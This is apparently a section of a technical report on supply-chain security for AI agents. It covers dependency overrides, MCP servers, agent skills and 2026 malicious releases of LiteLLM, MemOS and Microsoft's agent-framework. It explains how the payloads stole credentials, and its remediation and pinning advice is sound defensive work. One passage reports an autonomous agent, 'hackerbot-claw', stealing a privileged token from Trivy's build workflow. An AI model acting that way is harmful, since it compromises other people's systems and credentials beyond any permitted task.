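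The triage-agent developers could use a JavaScript bundler such as esbuild, which merges the agent and its dependencies into one file. The override takes effect when the developers install their project, so the bundler copies in the fixed parser. They then move web-tools to the development dependencies so that users' package managers no longer install it separately. However, a user's override can't change the merged code, and a scanner that reads lists of packages can't detect it. When someone finds the next flaw in html-parser, every user has to wait for a new triage-agent release.

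A container image packs the installed agent together with the operating system files it needs. If the build runs `npm ci` in the project's folder, everyone who runs the image gets html-parser 0.10.0. But the developers also have to rebuild the image when a system library in it has a flaw, and users keep the old code until they download the new image and restart the agent. If the agent downloads an MCP server each time it starts, the image doesn't include that server's code.

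### MCP servers that start from a command

Agents often start an MCP server by running a command from a configuration file. Suppose triage-agent looks up support tickets through a server called ticket-server:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tickets": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "ticket-server@latest"]
    }
  }
}
```

At launch, npx finds the newest ticket-server and installs it in the cache with its own dependency tree. If ticket-server also uses html-parser, triage-agent's override, lockfile and scans do not cover that copy. Replacing `@latest` with `@2.4.1` pins the server to one version, but npx still resolves the server's dependencies separately on each machine.

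uvx makes versions hard to predict in another way. It takes the latest release the first time someone runs a tool and reuses the cached copy afterwards. Two machines can therefore run different versions from the same configuration, and a security fix doesn't arrive on either until someone refreshes the cache or names a newer version.

For a JavaScript agent, the best remedy is usually to add ticket-server to the project's dependencies and point the command at the copy in `node_modules/.bin`. npm then resolves the server with everything else, and the override applies to it. In Python, the server's requirements may clash with the agent's. A separate uv project for the server avoids this, but it needs its own lockfile and its own copy of any override.

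Developers can do this only for servers they know about. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, from July 2026, examined how 1,723 open-source applications connect to MCP servers. The researchers searched GitHub for candidates, dropped projects with fewer than 10 stars, and used a language model to pick out the applications. They inspected 50 by hand to develop categories, then had a smaller model label the rest. When they checked 30 random applications by hand, they agreed with 96.5 percent of the labels.

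Of the applications the researchers could classify, 85.2 percent keep their list of servers in a file. A scanner that looked only for mcp.json, the most common name, would find 30.7 percent of these. One that looked for any configuration file with "mcp" in its name would find 69.1 percent. It would still miss the 14.8 percent of classified applications that keep the list only in a database. The researchers also found a few applications that had the server's address in their source code or took it from the command line.

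Most of the applications are assistants for end users, and users of a general-purpose assistant typically connect servers they choose themselves. The assistant's developers can't write overrides for servers they don't know about. However, 77.2 percent of the applications let the user enable or disable individual servers or tools, and disabling one may be the quickest response to a flaw that has no fix yet.

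The study's discussion adds that there is no vulnerability database for MCP servers. The researchers didn't measure this, and ordinary databases do contain advisories for flaws in MCP servers. These databases work reasonably well for a server published as a package, provided the scanner knows that the agent uses it. But no scanner can match an advisory to a remote server that doesn't disclose its version.

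### Remote servers that change

An agent connects to a remote MCP server at a web address. The server's operator chooses every package the server runs and can replace them at any time, without the agent's developers installing anything. If the server has a vulnerable parser, the developers can either ask the operator to update it or disconnect the agent from the server.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measures how much MCP servers change, using all 21,643 entries in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and their 72,606 records of published versions. About 73 percent of the version records list a package to install, and 36 percent list a remote address. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, the description, packages or remote addresses changed between successive versions in 51.1 percent, and 40.6 percent had at least one "silent" change, in which the server's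 identifiers stayed the same.

The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, even a corrected typo. Rewritten descriptions appeared on 3,242 servers, equivalent to about nine tenths of all the servers with silent changes. Descriptions can matter because a model may use them to choose tools, but the count doesn't separate harmless edits from significant ones.

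The more serious cases are the 370 servers, 4.2 percent of those compared, that moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these are routine migrations, but the registry cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover. An existing user's agent will connect to the new host if it looks the server up by name again, but not if it uses the old address it saved.

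A server gives an agent a description of each tool and its inputs, but the registry doesn't record these tool definitions. An operator can therefore change what a tool does without leaving a trace in the version records, and the census would not detect the change. Kraishan recommends that agents store each server's host and the hash of its package at first use, and alert the user if either changes. For a remote server, this would detect a change of host but not a change to the code running on the same host.

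Servers with silent changes also had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's scan of their source code. This is weak evidence that change itself is a warning sign, because the scanner searches for text patterns and only 56 percent of the findings Kraishan checked by hand were correct. The comparison also doesn't adjust for code size, although larger servers had more serious findings and may well change more often.

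### Skills with their own dependencies

A skill that contains a package.json is its own top-level project. If a user runs `npm install` in the skill's folder, npm reads the skill's overrides and ignores the agent's. The user can add an override to that package.json, but copying in a newer version of the skill may overwrite it.

Installing a Python skill's dependencies can undo an override. Suppose an override gives the Python edition of triage-agent html-parser 0.10.0, and a new skill's requirements.txt pins html-parser==0.9.5. If someone runs `pip install -r requirements.txt` in the agent's environment, pip replaces the fixed parser with the flawed one. The agent's pyproject.toml and lockfile still look correct. `uv sync` will restore the locked version, but the skill may then stop working. Giving each skill its own environment prevents the conflict, but this skill would still use the flawed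 parser.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, published in November 2026, shows how old these dependencies can be. It covers all 48,682 skills in the public registry ClawHub as of March 2026. The researchers compared the skills' dependencies with a vulnerability database, reviewed the flagged cases by hand, and then tested some of the flaws in a sandbox and with a live agent.

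The scan found a package version with a known CVE in 1,555 of the 3,128 skills whose dependencies it could resolve (49.6 percent). Those 1,555 skills are 3.2 percent of the registry. The denominator is small because most skills declare no packages and the scan left out npm skills without a lockfile. When a Python skill named a package without an exact version, the scanner chose one, so the skill's author may never have used the flagged version.

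In 78.3 percent of the affected skills, at least one CVE was already public when the author published the skill. Counting only versions that authors had pinned themselves, the share was 57.1 percent. A fixed version nearly always existed by then, so these authors didn't need to wait for an upstream fix. Many of the exact Python pins came from `pip freeze`, which lists every package in an environment, whether the skill needs it or not. Five authors' lists accounted for 85.8 percent of the vulnerable pins.

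Six months later, 88.7 percent of the skill-advisory pairs remained, and skill authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7 percent, even though 55 percent of the affected skills had received a new version. Updating a skill is therefore unlikely to fix its vulnerable dependencies.

Most of these flaws are probably harmless in practice. Only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0 percent) had a path from the agent's input to the vulnerable function, and 15 of those also needed a particular password file on the machine. By contrast, the researchers confirmed 315 skills whose own scripts would pass input from the agent to a command or run it as code. They tried to exploit 22 flaws in the skills' own code in the sandbox and succeeded with 21. An override cannot fix a skill's own script. The skill's author and everyone who has copied the folder have to change their copies.

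Install steps can bring in more software that no configuration file lists. The agent application doesn't run a skill's installation script automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md and may run commands in it. An estimated 910 skills had a risky install instruction in SKILL.md, such as downloading a script and running it immediately, compared with 40 that had one in an installation script.

A plugin that bundles skills and MCP servers can combine all of these cases, and none of its components has to appear in the agent's package.json.

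### Copied code and system libraries

Maintainers sometimes paste another project's source code into their own package, which is called vendoring. The copy has no entry in the dependency tree, so an override cannot replace it. It may also lack a version number. If web-tools contained a pasted copy of html-parser, the lasting fix would be a new release of web-tools. Until then, developers using web-tools could edit the installed package. npm 12's changelog lists `npm patch` commands for managing such edits.

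System libraries come from the operating system's package manager. For example, triage-agent might extract text from PDF attachments by running pdftotext, which the Linux distribution supplies as part of Poppler. npm and uv overrides can't change Poppler's version, so the developers have to install the distribution's update or rebuild the container image from a newer base. The same applies to Node.js or Python itself if it comes with the image.

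Some Python packages include compiled system libraries in their downloads. Pillow, a widely used image package, includes its own copies of several image decoders. Updating a decoder in the operating system doesn't fix the copy inside Pillow, but a newer version of Pillow can, and an override can select that version.

### An inventory of triage-agent

Suppose the company that develops triage-agent also runs it in a container. Besides ticket-server, the agent uses a remote calendar server and a skill called order-lookup, which has its own package.json.

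| Component | Who or what decides its version | Where to make the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| model-client and web-tools | The project's npm, from package.json and the lockfile | Update them in the project |
| html-parser, under web-tools | The project's npm, from web-tools' range or an override | Update web-tools, or write an override in the project |
| Code pasted into web-tools | web-tools' maintainers | A new web-tools release, or a local patch |
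| ticket-server and its dependencies | npx, when the agent starts | The launch command, or move the server into the project |
| Calendar server | Its operator | The operator's system; the developers can only disconnect |
| order-lookup's scripts | The skill's author and whoever copied the folder | The skill's source, then every copy |
| order-lookup's packages | npm, run in the skill's folder | The skill's own package.json and lockfile |
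| Poppler and Node.js | The container's base image and system package manager | Rebuild the image and redeploy |
| Copies of triage-agent that users install from npm | Each user's npm | A new release with changed dependencies, or the user's own override |

An advisory for html-parser could apply to most of these rows at once. To find the copies on disk, the developers can start the agent in a test container, let it launch its servers, and search the whole file system instead of the project's folder:

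```
find / -type d -path "*/node_modules/html-parser" 2>/dev/null
```

This finds the copies under web-tools, in npx's cache and in the skill's folder. It doesn't find code pasted into another package under a different name, so the developers would also have to search for a distinctive function name from the parser. They have to ask the operator about the calendar server.

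## Malicious releases of packages that agents use

Upgrading to a newer version usually fixed the accidental flaws described so far, but with a malicious release, the newest version is the dangerous one. Attackers published malicious versions of several agent packages in 2026. The best documented case involves LiteLLM, a Python package that gives a program one interface to many model providers. Sonatype's researchers point out in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that LiteLLM is a valuable target because it often has access to the API keys for all of those providers.

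### How LiteLLM lost its publishing credentials

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that many projects run automatically when they build a release. Trivy's GitHub repository had an automated workflow that ran with the project's privileges and that outsiders could trigger by proposing a change. An autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited this workflow and stole a privileged access token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates this first theft to late February 2026.

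Aqua disclosed the problem on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but over a few days instead of all at once. The company later acknowledged that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, a ready-made step that projects add to their builds. Builds that used one of those tags now ran TeamPCP's code under a familiar version number. Four minutes later, the group published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. SOCRadar also links TeamPCP to the later TanStack and Mistral AI compromises.

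According to SOCRadar, LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it ran the malicious scanner. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the scanner exposed an API token, the credential a project uses to upload releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that the attacker seems to have bypassed the build system and uploaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. SOCRadar mentions another account, in which the compromised build published them, but both incident reports point to stolen credentials.

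LiteLLM's build used Trivy, but the published package did not depend on it. Trivy was therefore absent from users' dependency trees, and overrides in their projects could not have changed its version.

### What versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 did

Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The attackers had added code to proxy_server.py, part of the LiteLLM proxy server, which forwards other programs' requests to models. The code ran when a program imported the proxy module, as HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains. A project that used LiteLLM only as a library might never have triggered it.

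Thirteen minutes later the attackers published 1.82.8, which contained the same code and a new file called litellm_init.pth. Python uses .pth files to find packages outside the usual folders, and each line normally names a folder to search. But Python also executes any line that begins with `import`. Its site module reads these files every time Python starts, so a .pth file with this harmless line would print a message whenever anyone ran any Python program in that environment:

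```
import sys; sys.stderr.write("This runs at every start\n")
```

Once LiteLLM 1.82.8 was installed, the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the agent never imported LiteLLM. Running the tests, starting an unrelated script or using pip was enough to trigger it. PyPI's report describes the malware as running on installation, which is nearly true on a build server that starts Python again seconds later. The usual reachability argument, that a flaw in unused code does little harm, doesn't apply to code that Python runs automatically.

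The payload collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. SOCRadar, citing the research team Unit 42, notes that the payload read the variables that usually hold OpenAI and Anthropic API keys. It encrypted the stolen data and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that doesn't belong to LiteLLM. If that failed, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the data there.

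When the malware found a Kubernetes token, it read the cluster's secrets and tried to start a privileged container on every machine. It also installed a background service, `~/.config/sysmon/sysmon.py`, that regularly checked for more code to run and remained after LiteLLM was uninstalled.

### How developers noticed the attack

Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, found the malware because it crashed his machine. According to *Anatomy of a supply chain attack*, he was testing an MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor that pulled in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, and his computer ran out of memory soon afterwards.

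The cause was a mistake by the attackers. Willison's *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (2026) reproduces the start of the .pth file, which launches a second Python process to run the payload. Each new process also reads the .pth file when it starts and launches another, until the machine fails. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that without this bug the theft would have gone on unnoticed. Version 1.82.7 had no .pth file, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) added that version to the warning only at 12:30 UTC, nearly two hours after the version's release.

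McMahon traced the crash with Claude Code, confirmed the finding by downloading a fresh copy in an isolated container, and reported it to PyPI, which received twelve other reports. Meanwhile, the attackers tried to suppress public discussion. Proulx (2026) found in *TeamPCP LiteLLM supply chain compromise* that they used a compromised GitHub account to close the issue describing the attack. Hundreds of bots also filled the issue with spam. A developer who checked only LiteLLM's repository would have seen the issue marked "not planned".

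### How long the versions were available

LiteLLM reported an exposure of about 40 minutes, a figure that has been repeated in much of the later coverage. PyPI reported that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the first upload and quarantine, which blocks downloads. The first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the first upload.

PyPI's figure is more likely to be right, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. People and build servers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only 68,000 downloads, even if every installation had fetched a malicious version. By PyPI's figure, the quarantine happened at about 13:11 UTC, counting from 10:39.

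Developers checking their own systems should search a longer period than either. According to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM recommends checking every installation up to 16:00 UTC, by which time its team and PyPI had deleted the packages.

PyPI also compared the 119,000 downloads with the normal rate and estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetch whatever version is newest. The download count isn't a count of infected machines, since one build server can download a package many times a day and security researchers download it too.

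### Who installed them and who escaped

Many affected developers, like McMahon, had not chosen LiteLLM. SOCRadar lists CrewAI, DSPy, OpenHands, MLflow and Arize Phoenix as projects that could install it as a dependency, and Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* adds Browser-Use and Opik. CrewAI coordinates several agents, OpenHands is a coding agent and Browser-Use lets a model operate a web browser. MLflow, Phoenix and Opik mainly record and evaluate what models do, so a team could also have installed LiteLLM through its monitoring tools. Users of these projects were exposed only if their package manager chose a LiteLLM version during those hours, with no lockfile or exact requirement to keep it on an older one.

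Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected. LiteLLM says this is because the image pins its dependencies and doesn't use the compromised packages from PyPI. The second reason matters more, because the attackers had credentials for PyPI but had not altered the source code, so a build that didn't fetch LiteLLM from PyPI got clean code. In addition, the newest image on LiteLLM's list of verified releases was only version 1.82.3. Developers who built their own image with a plain `pip install litellm` had no such protection.

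On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, according to LiteLLM's own summary. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that it was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC and in the official container images from 11:46 to 14:20. The affected image tags included `latest` and `main-stable`. Deployments that followed those tags could download the malware from the official source, but deployments pinned to an earlier image were safe. LiteLLM's private registry for enterprise customers was unaffected.

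The number of victims in March is uncertain, and the best-known estimate combines victims of two attacks. In August, researchers linked a large archive of stolen data to roughly 2,500 organisations, and many reports attributed all of it to LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of these organisations and found that the thieves had collected data from 95 percent of them before 24 March. Collection began on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. Most of the organisations were therefore probably exposed through Trivy, and avoiding LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 would not have protected them. An organisation's presence in the archive indicates that the thieves captured its data but does not show that anyone used its credentials.

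### MemOS and Microsoft's agent-framework

Later attacks on agent packages used different triggers. In September 2026, attackers compromised MemOS, a memory system for agents, with a payload that ran when the agent recalled a memory. A developer who installed such a package in a sandbox and checked that it started might see nothing wrong. Tests that replace the agent's memory with preset results would also miss the payload. By the time an agent recalls a memory, it is probably doing real work, with its credentials loaded and access to a user's data.

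The attack of 17 November, on agent-framework, again used a .pth file. The package is the official PyPI release of Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2. Both searched for Azure, AWS, GitHub and other credentials, and read the environment variables of up to 300 other running processes.

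agent-framework is a meta-package, one that exists mainly to install other packages. The malicious versions still required the genuine agent-framework-core 1.26.0, so agents went on working normally. A project that required only agent-framework-core would not have received the malicious file.

Detection was much faster than in March. PyPI quarantined the first version 31 minutes after it appeared at 20:35 UTC, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Two minutes after the quarantine, the attacker uploaded the second version, which PyPI removed in about eight minutes. TechRadar's rough estimate, based on the package's usual traffic, is about 150 downloads of the malicious versions, far below the 119,000 for LiteLLM.

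By 19 November nobody had publicly explained how the attacker got publishing access. Eurasia Review's *AI Writes The Code, Who Controls The Update?* reports that Microsoft later said the malicious code was in the published packages and not in the source repository. The same was true of LiteLLM in March. A developer who read every change on GitHub before updating would not have found the malicious code in either case, because the code that pip downloads doesn't have to match the code on GitHub.

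### Why an override can't prevent the first infections

A developer writes a security override after learning that a package version is unsafe. For an accidental flaw, this warning usually comes before anyone exploits it, but a malicious release causes harm from the first installation, before anyone has published an advisory or identified the version to replace.

Nobody reported the malicious LiteLLM versions to PyPI for the first 79 minutes. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), a copy of the advisory, is dated 25 March, the day after PyPI removed both versions, so a team that waited for the advisory would have written its override when fresh installations from PyPI were already safe. Teams could have acted sooner on FutureSearch's warning, but most of the exposure had already happened by then. Few teams could write, review and deploy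 an override in the eight minutes that agent-framework 1.26.2 was available.

Overrides written earlier for other reasons might or might not have helped. Suppose the Python edition of triage-agent used a framework that accepted any LiteLLM version from 1.80.0 up. A fresh resolution at 11:00 UTC on 24 March would have given these results:

| Override already in the project | Version installed |
| --- | --- |
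| None | 1.82.8 |
| `litellm>=1.82.0` | 1.82.8 |
| `litellm>=1.82.0,<1.83` | 1.82.8 |
| `litellm==1.82.6` | 1.82.6 |

The "at least" rule allows the malicious version because it accepts every version newer than the fix it was written for. An upper limit doesn't help here because the attackers numbered their releases as ordinary patches. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives `agent-framework>=1.26` as an example of a requirement that let in the November malware.

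An override with an exact version would have blocked 1.82.7, but only because it blocks all other releases, good or bad. The person writing it would have had no particular reason to distrust 1.82.7. The override also protects only one package. An agent may have hundreds of transitive dependencies, and writing an exact override for each would amount to maintaining a lockfile by hand.

Even an exact override in one of McMahon's own projects would not have reached the copy of LiteLLM that his editor plugin installed.

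### Overrides as an emergency measure

Once someone has identified a malicious release, an override can move the whole project to the last good version, even if the bad one came in through a package that the developers can't change. In March 2026, for example, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package that many MCP servers use to fetch data. An override to the last good version stopped new installations of a project from picking up a bad one.

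For LiteLLM in March, the rule in uv was:

```toml
[tool.uv]
override-dependencies = ["litellm==1.82.6"]
```

The rule should specify the good version instead of excluding the bad one. When PyPI quarantined agent-framework 1.26.1, a developer might have written `!=1.26.1`, but that rule allows 1.26.2, which the attacker published two minutes after the quarantine. LiteLLM's attackers also released a second version soon after the first. Pinning agent-framework to exactly 1.26.0, or LiteLLM to exactly 1.82.6, excludes both bad versions of that package and any others that an attacker who still has access may publish.

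In Python, a constraint is often enough, because parent packages' version ranges usually include the last good version, which projects were installing the day before the attack. For example, a pip user could put `litellm==1.82.6` in a constraints file. An override is necessary only if some package requires the malicious version or a newer one. npm has no constraints, so its users need an override in either case, or an exact direct dependency if the whole dependency tree uses one copy of the package.

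PyPI's response to an attack can prevent teams from following the rule. During the March attack, it quarantined all of LiteLLM, not just the two bad releases, so no version could be downloaded, as HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the LiteLLM supply chain attack* describes. A fresh installation from PyPI would have failed even with an override to 1.82.6, though a failed build is better than an infected one for an agent that holds valuable credentials. Until the quarantine ended, which FutureSearch recorded in an update at 20:15 UTC, a team needed a copy from its own cache or package mirror, preferably checked against a known hash.

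The override is less necessary once the registry has removed the malicious version, but it still matters if a company mirror has kept a copy, a lockfile recorded the bad version, or the attacker can still publish. Developers also have to commit the corrected lockfile, then rebuild and redeploy every image they built during the attack.

The emergency rule should also be temporary. LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March, six days after the attack. A project that kept the override to 1.82.6 would by chance have avoided the October attack too, but it would have gone almost seven months without updates, including security fixes. It is reasonable to remove the override once the maintainers have regained control of publishing and someone outside the project has examined a newer release.

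### Finding infected machines and replacing credentials

An override changes what the package manager installs next, but it can't retrieve a stolen key or remove the background service that the March malware left behind. SOCRadar's latest record of collected data is from 20:09 UTC on 24 March, about seven hours after the time PyPI gives for the quarantine, so infected machines may well have kept sending data after the packages became unavailable.

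Even looking for the malware can start it again. LiteLLM suggests running `pip show litellm` to see which version is installed, but pip is a Python program, and starting it on a machine with 1.82.8 runs the .pth file. After the November attack the security company StepSecurity advised users to isolate affected machines before running Python or pip. A file search avoids the problem:

```
find / -name "litellm_init.pth" 2>/dev/null
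find / -type d -name "litellm-1.82.[78].dist-info" 2>/dev/null
```

The first command looks for the .pth startup file in 1.82.8. The second looks for the folder where Python records an installed package's details, so it can also find 1.82.7, which lacks that file. Neither is conclusive, because many build servers delete their files after each job, including any malware that ran there. LiteLLM published scripts that search GitHub Actions and GitLab build logs for the two version numbers.

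If either version ran, LiteLLM advises treating every credential on the machine as compromised. For triage-agent, that would include the model provider's key, the support mailbox password, the ticket-server token and any cloud login the container could use. The list covers every credential the process could read, even if the agent never used it, so it would be shorter if the developers had kept credentials away from the agent's packages.

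Replacing stolen keys is urgent because attackers try them quickly. After the October attack, researchers at the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen AWS keys about four and a half hours after the theft. The attacker also checked whether the keys gave access to AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service, apparently to run them at the victims' expense.

Teams should replace credentials from a clean machine and revoke all the old ones at the same time. Aqua replaced its credentials in stages in early March, which may have let an attacker read the new secrets with an old token, leading to the Trivy attack and then the LiteLLM attack. Replacing stored passwords and keys may also not be enough. The November malware used the build system's identity to request new temporary tokens from Azure and GitHub. StepSecurity found no confirmation that it received any, but warned that replacing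 stored secrets does not cancel tokens already issued. Teams also have to review which cloud roles their build systems can assume and withdraw any that the attacker could have used.

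## Lockfiles, release delays and proof of origin

Developers can write an override against a malicious release only after someone has identified it. Before then, a team can still stop taking new versions automatically, wait before installing them, or check where they came from. The compromise of the TanStack packages in May 2026 is a good test of all these measures because the malicious versions had valid proof of origin.

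### Pinning direct dependencies

Pinning every direct dependency in package.json is the simplest way to stop automatic updates, but He and colleagues found that it achieves very little in npm. Security guides often recommend pinning, and the paper cites a survey that ranks it among the three safeguards with the best ratio of usefulness to cost.

They sampled 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm. For each project, they resolved the dependency tree at five dates, 90 days apart, from September 2022 to September 2023, using an npm option that ignores releases newer than a given date. They did this once with the project's original package.json and once with a copy that pinned every direct dependency to the lowest version its range allowed. Neither file changed during the year, so the comparison shows what happens when a team pins its dependencies and then leaves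 them alone.

To measure exposure to malicious releases, the researchers counted the links in each tree that declare a version range, which they call floating links. A malicious update can enter through any of these links at the next resolution. Pinning reduced the average count from 432 to 428, or about 1 percent. The average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.13 to 2.70, and the number of outdated direct dependencies rose from 6.0 to 8.8.

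The gain is small because a project controls few of its dependency links. The median GitHub repository had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, not counting build and test tools.

The researchers then used a regression to find out how the effect depends on the size of the tree. It compares each project with its own pinned copy and allows for changes over time that affect all projects. The published coefficients give this effect of pinning:

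```
change in ln(floating links + 1) = -0.519 + 0.084 × ln(packages in the tree)
```

If the result is negative, pinning reduces exposure. The result is zero when ln(packages) equals 0.519 / 0.084, or about 482 packages in the tree. He et al. report 498, and the difference comes from rounding in the published coefficients. In their sample, 26 percent of the GitHub repositories were above that size.

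| Packages in the tree | Result of the formula | Floating links after pinning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | -0.267 | About 23 percent fewer |
| 150 | -0.098 | About 9 percent fewer |
| 482 | 0 | No change |
| 1,683 | +0.105 | About 11 percent more |

The last row uses the number of packages OWASP's scan found in the lockfile of OpenAI's Agents SDK for JavaScript. That number includes development tools, but the researchers got similar results when they included such tools in their own dependency trees.

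The evidence that pinning does little good in npm is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The study counts links, so a package that two others require by range counts twice, although the second link adds little risk if the first already lets a malicious version in. The study also pins to the lowest allowed version, whereas most teams would probably pin the versions they already have, which are newer and less likely to clash with the rest of the tree.

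### Why pinning creates duplicates

The increase in large trees occurs because npm installs a second copy of a package when no single version fits every range. Suppose triage-agent also uses http-lib directly and declares ^3.2.0, while web-tools requires ^3.4.0. http-lib itself requires two small helper packages, each by a range. npm can install one copy of http-lib, 3.4.1, for both triage-agent and web-tools. This part of the tree then has four floating links: one from triage-agent to http-lib, one from web-tools to http-lib, and two from http-lib to its helpers.

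If the developers pin their own requirement to 3.2.0, web-tools can't use that version, so npm installs two copies:

```
triage-agent
├── http-lib 3.2.0      (pinned)
│   ├── helper-a        (range)
│   └── helper-b        (range)
└── web-tools 1.6.2
    └── http-lib 3.4.1  (range)
        ├── helper-a    (range)
        └── helper-b    (range)
```

The developers have removed one floating link but gained two, which raises the total from four to five. Pinning can't have this effect in Python, because an environment there holds only one version of each package. For Python, He and colleagues expect pinning to bring a marginal benefit but cause more version conflicts.

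The study didn't test overrides, and its result doesn't carry over to them directly. A pin changes only the project's own link to http-lib, but a global override changes every link to it. If the developers set both their direct dependency and an override to 3.4.1, web-tools gets the same version, npm installs one copy, and only the two links to the helpers still float. An override that applies under a single parent can still create a duplicate. Exact overrides also go out of date, which is the other drawback of pinning in the study.

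### Pinning in a hundred key packages

He and colleagues also asked whether a few maintainers could protect everyone else. They built a network of about 1.6 million npm packages and simulated attacks on the 1,000 packages with the greatest reach. Without any defence, compromising one of these affected 1.93 percent of npm downloads on average.

They then let the maintainers of up to 100 packages act as defenders, who pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update. Choosing defenders worked best when it combined a package's downloads with the number of dependency paths that run through it. With ordinary pinning, 20 defenders reduced the average damage by 12 percent and 100 defenders reduced it by 30 percent.

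Ordinary pinning covers only a package's direct dependencies. If web-tools pins html-parser, it won't bring its users a malicious html-parser, but it could still bring them a malicious package from further down the dependency tree. The researchers therefore simulated a feature that npm doesn't have, in which a package passes its whole pinned tree on to the projects that install it. With this feature, 20 defenders reduced the damage by 51 percent and 100 defenders by 76 percent.

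These figures are optimistic because the simulation assumes that the defenders review each update immediately and recognise every malicious one, which would be a lot of work for volunteers. npm has also moved away from the proposed feature, since version 12 ignores shrinkwrap files, which came closest to it.

### What a committed lockfile stops

For applications, He and colleagues recommend a lockfile, because it fixes every package in the tree instead of only the direct dependencies. The developers have to commit it to the repository, which 44 percent of the GitHub projects in the study had done. They also need an installation command that refuses to change it:

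```
npm ci
pnpm install --frozen-lockfile
yarn install --immutable
uv sync --locked
```

These commands stop with an error if the lockfile no longer matches the project's configuration, whereas an ordinary `npm install` resolves again.

On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. A build server that ran `npm ci` at 19:30 with a lockfile from the day before was safe, even if the project's version ranges allowed the new releases.

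The hashes in a lockfile protect against a different attack, in which someone replaces the file for a package version the project already uses. If an attacker broke into a company's package mirror and replaced the file for http-lib 3.4.1, the new file's hash would not match the one in the lockfile, and the installation would fail.

A lockfile doesn't help if it already contains the malicious version. If a developer had run `npm update` at 19:25 that evening and committed the result, the lockfile would contain the malicious version with its correct hash, and every later strict installation would install it. In its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), TanStack therefore tells users to pin the affected packages to versions from before the attack, delete the lockfile and reinstall.

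That advice carries a risk of its own, because deleting the lockfile makes npm choose every other package again, and the same malware was spreading to other projects that night. npm's `--before` option makes this safer:

```
npm install --before=2026-05-11T19:00:00Z
```

With this option, npm ignores newer versions when it resolves the dependency tree. Developers can then commit the new lockfile and return to strict installations.

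Strict installation also keeps any vulnerability discovered later, such as the pdfminer.six flaws. Refreshing the lockfile brings in the fix, but each refresh could also bring in a malicious release.

### Release delays

A release delay makes refreshing safer by refusing versions that are too new. The team relies on someone else finding a malicious release before the delay runs out. pnpm introduced its setting in September 2025 on the grounds that registries usually remove such versions within an hour. npm followed in February 2026, according to Socket's *npm Introduces minimumReleaseAge and Bulk OIDC Configuration* (2026). JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a support page for a company package server, compares the defaults:

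| Package manager | Setting | Unit | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| npm 11.10 and later | `min-release-age` | Days | Off |
| pnpm 11 and later | `minimumReleaseAge` | Minutes | 1,440 (one day) |
| Yarn 4, recent versions | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | Minutes, or text such as `1d` | One day |

npm sets the release delay in days and pnpm sets it in minutes, so a week is 7 in npm but 10080 in pnpm. A developer who copied the 7 into pnpm's setting would get a delay of seven minutes. A Hacker News user shows that uv's equivalent, `exclude-newer`, accepts text such as `"7 days"`. Pareto Security's *Package managers delay new releases (Windows)*, a checklist for company computers, asks for a delay of at least seven days and lists similar settings for pip, Poetry and conda.

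A delay holds back security fixes as well as malicious releases, because both are new. The table below compares the TanStack attack with an urgent fix for triage-agent's html-parser. It assumes a one-day delay with no exceptions and an html-parser advisory that appears 40 minutes after the fix, about as quickly as the first pdfminer.six advisory did. The TanStack times come from OSV and two summaries of the project's postmortem, one by devtake and one by GDS K S (*TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise*).

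| Time after publication | Malicious TanStack versions | Fixed html-parser 0.10.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The project keeps the older, safe versions | The project keeps the flawed 0.9.5 |
| 20 minutes | Outside researchers have found the attack | |
| 40 minutes | | The advisory appears, so attackers can read about the flaw |
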